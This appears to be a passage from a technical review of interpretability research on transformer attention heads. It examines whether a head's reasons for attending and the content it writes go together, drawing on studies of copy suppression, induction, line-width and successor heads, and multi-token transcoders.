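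The single reason also belongs to a pair of components rather than a head. L1H1 in this layer is the model's main previous-token head, but only about 60% of its attention goes to the previous token. It also attends to punctuation, brackets and line breaks through the key component k:119, which matters on 16% of tokens. This component interacts with the same query component, q:316, but most strongly at longer distances.

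Almost every head in the layer has some version of this second interaction, but its range varies by head. L1H0 and L1H5 attend to punctuation a few tokens back, and L1H4 to punctuation much further back. In L1H1, the interaction seems mainly to make a punctuation mark attend more to itself.

L1H1 may therefore attend to a token for at least two reasons, recency and punctuation, which share a query component but differ on the key side. A broad description such as "find a nearby landmark" might cover both, but it wouldn't predict that one interaction weakens with distance while the other is strongest further away.

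L1H1's output looks at least as varied. On text where k:119 matters, the researchers listed the five output components most closely aligned with this head. The components' automatic labels mention names and citations, the starts of lines, text inside parentheses or formulas, mathematical symbols, and paragraph boundaries. These labels are rough, and the researchers found that some miss an obvious pattern. The list also covers only text with punctuation or similar tokens, so it probably makes formatting look more prominent than it is. L1H1 seems to attend for a few reasons and write several kinds of content, and only the component pair cleanly combines one reason with many kinds of content.

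All of this assumes that the decomposition describes the original model accurately. With only the components marked as important switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. In the removal test, the search for damaging combinations had changed the predictions by a KL divergence (a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ) of 0.83 after 20 steps and 25.3 after 160. Some components marked as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in certain combinations. The researchers argue, however, that perfect robustness isn't desirable, because an unlimited search can exploit random noise in weights that the model isn't using.

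### Many reasons, one way of writing

Copying is useful in many situations, so it is a natural candidate for the reverse arrangement. Luger and colleagues found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5. Early-layer heads often match identical tokens, while middle-layer heads match more loosely. Some match a word with its translation or its opposite, and others match the first items of two lists.

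The head that connects "gleam" with "dream" is one of the less specialized ones. In the same poem, it also performs ordinary induction, attending from a later "I'm" to the token that followed an earlier "I'm". It therefore responds to repeated words as well as repeated sounds.

It is doubtful that this counts as QK polysemanticity, because a repeated word also repeats its sound, so one rule about similar sounds might cover both cases. The evidence for the contrast between the head's loose matching and its literal copying is also limited. Luger and colleagues found that contrast by analysing a single pair of tokens with Kamath and colleagues' attribution method.

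The answer selection head more plausibly attends for several reasons. When the model answers a multiple-choice question, a query feature for being about to give the answer interacts with a key feature for the correct answer. When the model labels sentiment or continues a dialogue, entirely different features interact. For instance, the multiple-choice query feature never occurs together with the sentiment key feature. If we count each set of feature pairs separately, the head has at least three reasons for attending, although it copies in every case.

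But all three cases also fit a single pattern, in which earlier layers have marked some content as relevant, the model is about to produce content that matches the mark, and the head connects the two. Luger and colleagues have some evidence that the head treats these cases alike. When plotted, its queries, keys and outputs each form one continuous cloud, whereas those of the head that joins split years and words form separate clusters.

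The head's weights also map the "correct answer" feature and other features for relevant content to almost the same key direction. The head may have one general rule, or training may have put unrelated rules in one direction because they never apply in the same text. A general rule should also work for untested kinds of relevant content, whereas separate rules would work only for the content they were learned on.

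Luger and colleagues lean towards the view that the answer selection head has a single job, but they checked only a handful of examples. They expect that a good decomposition of the layer would keep this head's behaviour as one high-rank unit, and would divide the head for split years, split words and line breaks into three units. If they are right, the answer selection head is single-purpose on both halves. Otherwise, it attends for several reasons but moves one kind of content, a combination that the nuclear-norm penalty tends to leave in one head.

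### Two ways to attend that share most of their content

In one case in layer 1 of the decomposed model, two routes to attention lead to mostly the same content. The query component q:308 responds to linking verbs, such as forms of "to be", "seems" and "remains", and strongly to most of them. But it usually matters to the model's predictions only when the verb follows "it", "there" or "here", as in "it is unusual" or "there was a problem", and seldom when it follows "he" or "they".

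A query can affect attention only if some key matches it, and q:308 has two strong matches, the key components k:218 and k:485. k:218 responds to "it", and k:485 responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Both interactions are strongest in L1H3, with a smaller contribution in L1H5.

The two keys overlap but are not interchangeable. In the phrase "make it probable", k:218 draws attention to "it" but k:485 does not. The rule involving k:218 is also crude, because a verb late in a text may attend to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

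For each of the two key components, the researchers looked for the value components most likely to matter on the same tokens. Four of these, v:744, v:180, v:946 and v:649, were found for both keys, while v:448 was found only for k:485. Together, the five value components seem to carry information about both grammar and meaning.

This overlap is weaker evidence of shared content than it appears, because both keys respond to "it", and the same value components must accompany both keys on any token they share. What v:448 reads is unknown, but it may be some property of "there" or "here", which k:218 does not respond to. Comparing "there" with "it" directly would better show how much the contents differ.

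The reasons are also closely related, so this isn't a case of two unrelated reasons sharing one kind of content. It does show that a head's reasons can share most of their content and still differ in one component, which the description "several reasons, one content" would miss.

### A head that may be simple on both halves

Some heads may be single-purpose throughout. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) describes one in GPT-2 Small, H10.7, whose main role is to stop the model from repeating words by mistake. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers its logit, leaving more probability for "war".

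Each half was checked against the weights. For the output-value half, this meant calculating what the head would write if it attended to a single token. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the attended token's own logit was among the ten that fell the most. On real text where the head attended strongly, the figure was 78.2%.

One test of the query-key half calculated the head's score for every token in the vocabulary, using a query that contained only a prediction of one token. The predicted token had the highest score in 95.7% of cases. The head is unlikely to be just matching similar vectors, even though GPT-2 Small uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token already in the text instead of a prediction.

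McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression to see how much of its effect remained. They restricted each half separately and then both together, on ordinary web text.

| What they kept | Share of the head's effect preserved |
|---|---|
| Only the part of each output that lowers the attended token's own logit | 81.1% |
| Only outputs from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly | 95.2% |
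| Both restrictions together | 76.9% |

Here 100% means the model's predictions don't change, and 0% means they change as much as when the head's direct effect on the output is replaced by its average. In the 1% of cases where the head has the largest effect, the combined figure rises to 88.1%.

The restriction on the query-key half was looser, which may be why that half looks simpler in these results. In a 1,000-token text, it keeps about 50 tokens and all the attention they receive, whatever caused it. A stricter version, which kept only the part of the query that represents token predictions, preserved less of the effect. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that the head's queries contain other information they don't yet understand.

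The restriction on the output-value half may be too tight. If the head also lowers "loves" when it attends to "love", the calculation counts that as unexplained, even though it is part of the same job. Some of the unexplained 23% could still come from an unrelated role.

The same description also explains behaviour found in other settings, which strengthens the case for a single job. In the "John and Mary" sentences, H10.7 lowers the score of the correct name. On repeated sequences of random tokens, it lowers the score of the token that would continue the repetition. In both cases it suppresses a token that the model is about to copy, and it does so more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. The description is also precise enough for a program to check on every token of a large text, unlike the loose template for the answer selection head.

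### The same reading, opposite writing

A copying head and a copy suppression head can attend to the same earlier word, but the first raises the word's probability and the second lowers it. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen3-14B, which has 1,600 heads. The prompt listed 5,651 diagnosis codes, and the model had to assign codes from this list to hospital discharge summaries. The first letter of a code indicates a broad clinical area.

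Saha Roy measured how much each head contributed to the model's preference for this letter at the point where the model wrote it, and identified the 16 heads that supported the choice most and the 16 that opposed it most. Copying the supporting heads' outputs into a run on another patient's summary restored 76% of the original preference, while copying the opposing heads' outputs pushed the model further away from the original letter.

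Yet the supporting and opposing heads attended to much the same part of the list. For each head, Saha Roy calculated what share of its attention to the list fell on codes with the chosen letter, then divided this by those codes' share of the list. A head with no preference scores 1. The supporting heads averaged 3.54 and the opposing heads 3.11, compared with 0.87 for 16 random heads. When the model had to choose between two similar codes, the supporting heads scored 3.94 and the opposing heads 3.61. Attention to the relevant codes therefore suggests that a head affects the choice, but does not show whether the head supports or opposes it.

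The ratio doesn't measure how much of a head's total attention goes to the list, so an opposing head could take much of what it writes from elsewhere. Similar attention also doesn't guarantee a similar role. Two supporting heads, L26H36 and L28H21, each put nearly half of their attention on codes with the chosen letter, but when Saha Roy stopped them from attending to those codes, L28H21 typically lost 70% of its effect and L26H36 only 33%. Saha Roy didn't run an equivalent test on the opposing heads, so it isn't known how much of their opposition comes from the codes they read.

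## Heads mixed on both halves, and whether reasons and contents go together

The copy suppression head in GPT-2 Small may have one job on each half. Another head could attend for several unrelated reasons and also write several unrelated kinds of content, but few heads have been studied closely enough on both halves to tell whether they do this. Researchers found in 2023 that head 1.4 of a four-layer model with no MLP layers attends in at least three ways, but they made no meaningful progress in explaining how. H10.2 in GPT-2 Small does two jobs, but ablating the whole head couldn't show which half mixes them. The best candidate for a head mixed on both halves is the one in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links split years, split words and successive line breaks.

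### The line-width head

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) first found this head while studying a narrower task in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which examines how the model continues text whose lines all break at about the same width. Where the next line break belongs depends on how many characters the current line has, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit. Some features at each line break record the width of the line that just ended. The line-width head helps compute that width by attending from one line break to the previous one, and character-counting heads in the layer before also contribute.

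Luger and colleagues then examined the head across a broad sample of text and found that it also joins split years and split words. These three behaviours covered most of the examples they browsed.

Tokens that look different to a reader may look the same to a head. To check, the researchers used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. For n vectors v_m with mean v̄, it starts from the matrix

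C = (1/n) Σ_m (v_m − v̄)(v_m − v̄)ᵀ

The eigenvector of C with the largest eigenvalue is the first principal component, the eigenvector with the next largest is the second, and so on. Each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. A plot along the first two or three components keeps as much of the variance as a plot with that many dimensions can.

The researchers took the token pairs for which the head's output was largest and made three PCA plots, showing the queries at the attending tokens, the keys at the attended tokens, and the outputs. They coloured the points by simple rules about tokens. For example, the "years" colour marked pairs in which a three-digit number attends to a "1" directly before it. The rules did not use the PCA, but the colours fell into separate clusters in all three plots.

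The query and key plots are evidence about the query-key half, and the output plot about the output-value half. Luger and colleagues used these plots and the attention patterns to conclude, with fair confidence, that the head is polysemantic. They still treat PCA as a source of hypotheses, because the directions with the most variance may not be the ones that matter. Suppose a head's keys have two coordinates. One behaviour has keys at (10, 1) and (10, −1), the other has keys at (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and every query is (0, 1). The first coordinate accounts for 99% of the variance, so the plot shows two distant clusters, one for each behaviour. But the scores depend only on the second coordinate, so both behaviours get the same scores. A large but irrelevant variation can also hide a small difference that controls attention.

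Like the cosines between projected features, the query and key plots depend on how the model factors W_QK. The output plot doesn't have this problem, because it uses the product W_OV.

A more basic worry is that three-digit numbers, word endings and line breaks probably already form separate clusters in the residual stream, and most heads would keep them apart whether or not they used the difference. Plotting the same tokens through another head in the layer would show how much of the separation is specific to this head. Gurnee and colleagues similarly compared a related head's query-key geometry with the raw stream and with a random head from the same layer.

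### The cutoff at 1986

Luger and colleagues don't explain why the head attends strongly only for years up to 1986, even though the attributions suggest a rule that covers every year up to 1999.

Their test changed only the year in a fixed sentence, though. The model processes text from left to right, so the key and value at the "1" are identical for 1776 and 1999. Only the query, at the last three digits, can differ. The cutoff therefore comes from the query side, and the output-value half would write the same content from the "1" for either year if the head attended to it.

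The cutoff also helps show how many jobs the head has. If the head followed one broad rule, "join the pieces of a split item", which would cover both years and long words, it should also join the pieces of 1999. It mostly doesn't, which counts against the broad rule, though a general rule could have an exception.

The attention patterns, the geometry of the keys and the cutoff are fairly good evidence that the query-key half has several reasons for attending. The evidence that the output-value half is polysemantic comes mainly from one plot, which a head that only copied could also produce.

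If each reason has its own content, the head should be easy to split into separate heads. Extending the calculation for two skip-trigrams to three equal and independent pairs gives a nuclear-norm penalty, at β = 0.75, of 5.2 for one head and 3 for three separate heads.

### A successor head that does more than count

A successor head maps an item in a series to the next item, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "1" to "2". Such heads occur in language models with as few as 31 million parameters and as many as 12 billion. He et al. cite them as examples of polysemantic heads because they also copy tokens, produce acronyms and favour numbers greater than an earlier one. But the evidence for these other behaviours comes from one head, L12H0 in a Pythia model, so it may not apply to successor heads in general.

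All four behaviours are defined by how the promoted token relates to an earlier one, so they are evidence about what the head writes but don't show why it attended. A head with a single rule, such as "attend to the last item in a series", could produce several of these behaviours if the attended items differed.

W_OV also restricts how these behaviours can share a head. If the stream vector at an attended "3" is the same in two texts, the head can't write "4" in one and "3" in the other. It could copy some kinds of token and increment others. Earlier layers could also mark the "3" differently in the two texts. Or the head could raise both "3" and "4" each time, and the rest of the model would then determine which one is output. Only in the first two cases would the head write different contents in different situations.

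Succession and "greater than" may also be one operation. A head that boosts every number greater than the attended one, and the next number most, would appear to do both. The incrementing is probably less varied than a list of examples suggests, since successor heads in different models rely on features that encode a number's remainder after division by ten. Copying and acronyms are harder to describe as part of the same operation. L12H0 is therefore a good example of a head with mixed output, but a weaker example of one mixed on both halves.

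### What it would mean for reasons and contents to go together

If each of a head's reasons for attending goes with its own content, one can describe the head as doing several small jobs. Otherwise, one has to describe where it attends separately from what it writes.

Researchers have tested or assumed several easily confused versions of the idea that a head's reasons for attending go together with the contents it moves. Friedman and colleagues assume that the feature that attracts attention to a token also supplies the content. Jermyn and colleagues ask whether the information a head moves is simpler to describe when one takes account of how it moves. Both differ slightly from asking whether the reason a head attended predicts what it will write.

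In an induction head, the key and value weights read different features, so the assumption of Friedman and colleagues fails. But the head always copies after a match, so the simplest description may still be one that joins the match with the copying.

The features that a head's key side responds to sometimes partly overlap with those its value weights read. For the small Lorsa head that predicts "you", He and colleagues found that the value weights read features for "you" and "your". The key side responds to features for the token before "you", such as "thank", and also to the feature for "you" itself. Because this head can write only "you", attending to other tokens would be of little use. An ordinary induction head can copy anything, so its attention doesn't need to depend on the content in this way. Splitting a head into units with one content each could therefore make reasons and contents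 look more closely tied than they are in the original head.

### Learning what moves along with how it moves

The main experiments on coupling come from Jermyn and colleagues, who trained the 100,000-feature replacement attention layers mentioned earlier, which they call multi-token transcoders. A transcoder is a network that imitates part of a model using a large set of sparse features. A multi-token transcoder adds a way to move those features between positions.

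Each feature has three parts. An encoder calculates its strength f_k(x_j) at the source token. A head loading vector then combines the attention patterns of the original heads into one pattern for this feature, and a decoder writes a direction d_k at the destination. Leaving out constants, the output at position i is

y_i = Σ_k d_k Σ_j (Σ_h m_kh A^h_ij) f_k(x_j)

Here A^h is the attention pattern of head h, and m_kh is how much feature k uses it. Each feature can also use an extra pattern in which every token attends only to itself. This pattern can represent computation that doesn't move information.

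The researchers trained these transcoders on single layers of an 18-layer model, with penalties that kept most features inactive. Many of the resulting features were easy to interpret. One attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and the value it writes changes sign once the negation appears.

If what moves and how it moves are coupled, an encoder that learns both together should find better features than one that learns only what the stream contains. In the first of two tests of this idea, Jermyn and colleagues took ordinary SAE features and, for each text, passed each feature through whichever head moved it most. They then compared the resulting examples with those from the transcoder. The transcoder's features were somewhat cleaner, which they counted as weak evidence for coupling.

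In that comparison, an SAE feature is at a disadvantage because it is restricted to one head, while a transcoder feature can combine several. But the SAE feature also has an advantage, because its best head is chosen separately for each text, which isn't done for the transcoder.

In a second, quantitative test, the researchers trained an SAE in the usual way while training a separate decoder to move each of its features through one head. The decoder's training signal couldn't change the encoder, so the features reflected only what was in the residual stream. The researchers compared this setup with a transcoder that also used one head per feature but whose encoder could adapt to the task.

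The jointly trained model did somewhat better when both models used very few active features and made large errors. Everywhere else it was about as good or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and many attended broadly or mixed unrelated things. From the two tests, the researchers concluded that the halves are likely coupled and that methods should study them jointly. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

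This is reasonable evidence that an SAE's features are a poor starting point for describing attention. It is weaker evidence about reasons and contents, because the SAE may have done worse simply because its encoder has to describe everything in the stream, including information that no head in the layer reads. The transcoder can use all its features for information that helps predict its target. When the target is the attention layer's output, the transcoder would have an advantage even if every head moved every content for every reason.

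A fairer comparison would use an encoder that learns what the heads read but not where they attend. Jermyn and colleagues trained SAEs on the heads' value vectors, which is close to this, but used the SAEs to study other questions.

The transcoder also takes its attention patterns from the original heads. If a head attends for two reasons, both are already mixed into its pattern A^h, and no choice of m_kh can separate them using that head alone. The experiments can therefore test whether contents go with particular heads or mixtures of heads, but not whether they go with particular reasons inside a head. The researchers say explicitly that this method doesn't address how attention patterns form.

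### How much content shares one pattern

The head loading vectors show more directly which features go together. Features with nearly the same loading vector share an attention pattern, so they must differ in the information they move. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the vectors with k-means clustering, which assigns each vector to the nearest of a chosen number of centres, and found that many groups made sense. One group helped identify the current token's position in its sentence or clause, another probably helped predict delimiters, and a third performed induction in code.

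These groups are themselves some evidence of coupling, because features that share an attention pattern would have little in common if the model had distributed contents among patterns at random.

The smooth power-law distribution of group sizes held as the researchers varied the number of groups over many orders of magnitude. Because looking at only one layer might obscure the result, they repeated the analysis with an SAE trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10, which had the clearest induction heads. The distribution was very similar.

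The researchers suggest that attention behaviours lie on a continuum. Some induction might move large parts of the stream and some only small parts, while a behaviour resembling a skip-trigram might move several dimensions instead of one. On that view, a question such as "does this attention pattern have its own content?" has no general answer, because patterns range from carrying almost a single content to carrying a great many.

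However, a group of fifty features could span far fewer than fifty dimensions, because the dictionary has 100,000 features, many more than the stream has dimensions, and features in a group could overlap heavily. A group's size can also overstate the number of unrelated contents, because training can divide one kind of copying among many features. The smooth distribution is evidence against two distinct families of attention behaviour, but it doesn't show how many unrelated contents a typical pattern carries.

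### Rules in which one feature does both

Friedman and colleagues tried to write each attention output feature as a list of rules. They trained an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of every head in GPT-2 Small. For the input, they used existing SAEs with 24,576 features, which gives about 600 million possible pairs of query and key features.

A typical rule is "If … then". In one first-layer head, the feature for "If" strongly promotes an output feature, and the query feature for "then" attends strongly to "If". The rule predicts that this output feature will be active at "then" when "If" appeared earlier. The same input feature must both attract the attention and supply the content, because the method first selects the 100 features that most promote the output, then looks for queries that attend to them.

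The researchers sampled 100 output features from each head and found that about 100 rules were enough to describe most of them well. Later layers needed more rules, and the results were worse. This appears to support the assumption that the same feature both attracts attention and supplies the content the head moves, since the rules wouldn't work if the selected features never attracted attention.

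But the test isn't very sensitive to that assumption. Half of the test texts were those where the output feature was most active, and the other half were random texts where it was inactive. A rule could pass largely because its key word is common in the first group and rare in the second. If the output feature responds to talk of vehicles, the word "truck" will help to predict it even if some other property of the token attracts the attention. Repeating the test with the same key features but random query features would show how much the attention half of each rule contributes.

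The method would also miss Friedman and colleagues' counterexample, an output feature that is active when the previous token is an adjective. A search that starts from the content would find the adjective features but no queries that attend specifically to adjectives. Previous-token heads like this one appear in many models.

### When a token draws attention and suppresses the output

Their "absence rules" seem to separate the halves more sharply. One output feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" attends to an earlier "://". If the word "twitter" also appears, "com" attends to it more strongly than to "://", and the output feature is suppressed.

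| Attended feature | Attention score from "com" | Effect on the output feature |
|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.079 | 0.119 |
| "twitter" | 0.097 | −0.007 |

The last column shows that "twitter" hardly writes against the output. It suppresses the output mostly by drawing attention away from "://". If both features are equally strong, losing the content of "://" accounts for about 94% of the drop when attention moves from "://" to "twitter".

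Friedman and colleagues started from each output feature's strongest key and query, then counted as a distractor any other key that gets a higher score from the same query and has a negative effect on the output. They put the share of first-layer features with a distractor at over a quarter in one place and over a third in another. Overall, they report that a majority of features have one, with higher shares in later layers, but all these figures need a baseline.

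If all these numbers were random and independent, and half of the effects were negative, a third of output features would have a distractor. The chosen pair has the highest score among 24,576 queries, but on average one other key would still score higher for the same query, and half of such keys would have a negative effect. The first-layer figure is therefore about what chance would produce. The majority in later layers is higher than that, but some of the difference could come from a few keys that attract attention from almost every query, as the first token often does.

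The distractors are still real. In the first layer, the researchers added one to four copies of a distracting word to the start of texts that matched a rule, and the output feature weakened with each copy. In ordinary text, 5% to 25% of the examples that matched a rule also contained its distractor.

But absence rules can occur even when reasons and contents pair one to one. Suppose the head writes "end of a web address" when "com" attends to "://", and "end of a Twitter address" when "com" attends to "twitter". Because "://" and "twitter" compete for attention, "twitter" suppresses the first output. Someone who examines only that output would see "twitter" attract attention and contribute nothing to it, and would have to look at the head's other outputs to find what "twitter" contributes.

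### How far the findings conflict

The two bodies of work disagree less than their wording suggests. Jermyn and colleagues found that it helps to learn contents together with the patterns that move them. The adjective example of Friedman and colleagues shows that the feature attracting attention can differ from the feature moved. Both can be true of one head. A transcoder could represent the example with a feature for adjectives that uses the pattern of a previous-token head, which would count as a success for joint learning. The example does conflict with the shortcut of searching for one feature that both attracts attention and is moved. Friedman and colleagues themselves propose learning the input features jointly with the attention outputs, citing the preliminary results of Jermyn and colleagues.

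Neither group measured whether different reasons within one layer bring different contents. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has some evidence, because it lists the value components most likely to matter on the same tokens as a given key component. The list for k:119, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, has 17 different entries. The lists for the two key components that respond to "it" and "there" have five between them. Only v:946 appears both there and on the list for k:119. So attending to punctuation brings mostly different contents from attending to "it" or "there".

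This may be due more to the text than to the weights. Commas and pronouns hold different information, so any head that attended to both would write different things for each, even if its W_OV copied everything. The same explanation may also apply to the line-width head, since each of its reasons for attending leads to a different kind of token. In both cases the reason predicts the content, but the head need not have learned any connection between its two halves.

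In the heads that count characters, the query-key and output-value weights themselves must fit together. Gurnee and colleagues found that each of these heads attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. For example, a hypothetical head might attend to the line break for the first 5 tokens and later spread its attention over up to 10. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the line break, its W_OV writes an estimate of 5 × 4 = 20 characters. Once none of its attention is on the line break, the current token must be at least 15 tokens into the line, and the head writes an estimate of 60 characters. The head then adjusts its estimate for whether the tokens it attends to are longer or shorter than average.

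The estimate of 20 characters makes sense only for a head that stops attending to the line break after about five tokens, because the line break itself does not imply that number. The same W_OV in a head with a different attention pattern would give the wrong count.

Other heads in the same circuit don't need such a close fit. They detect that a line is nearly full by matching the number of characters so far with a slightly larger line width, which makes them attend to the previous line break. Gurnee and colleagues note that this also works with other separators, such as a double line break or a vertical bar, because the query-key half compares the character count with the line width and the output-value half copies whichever separator is there.
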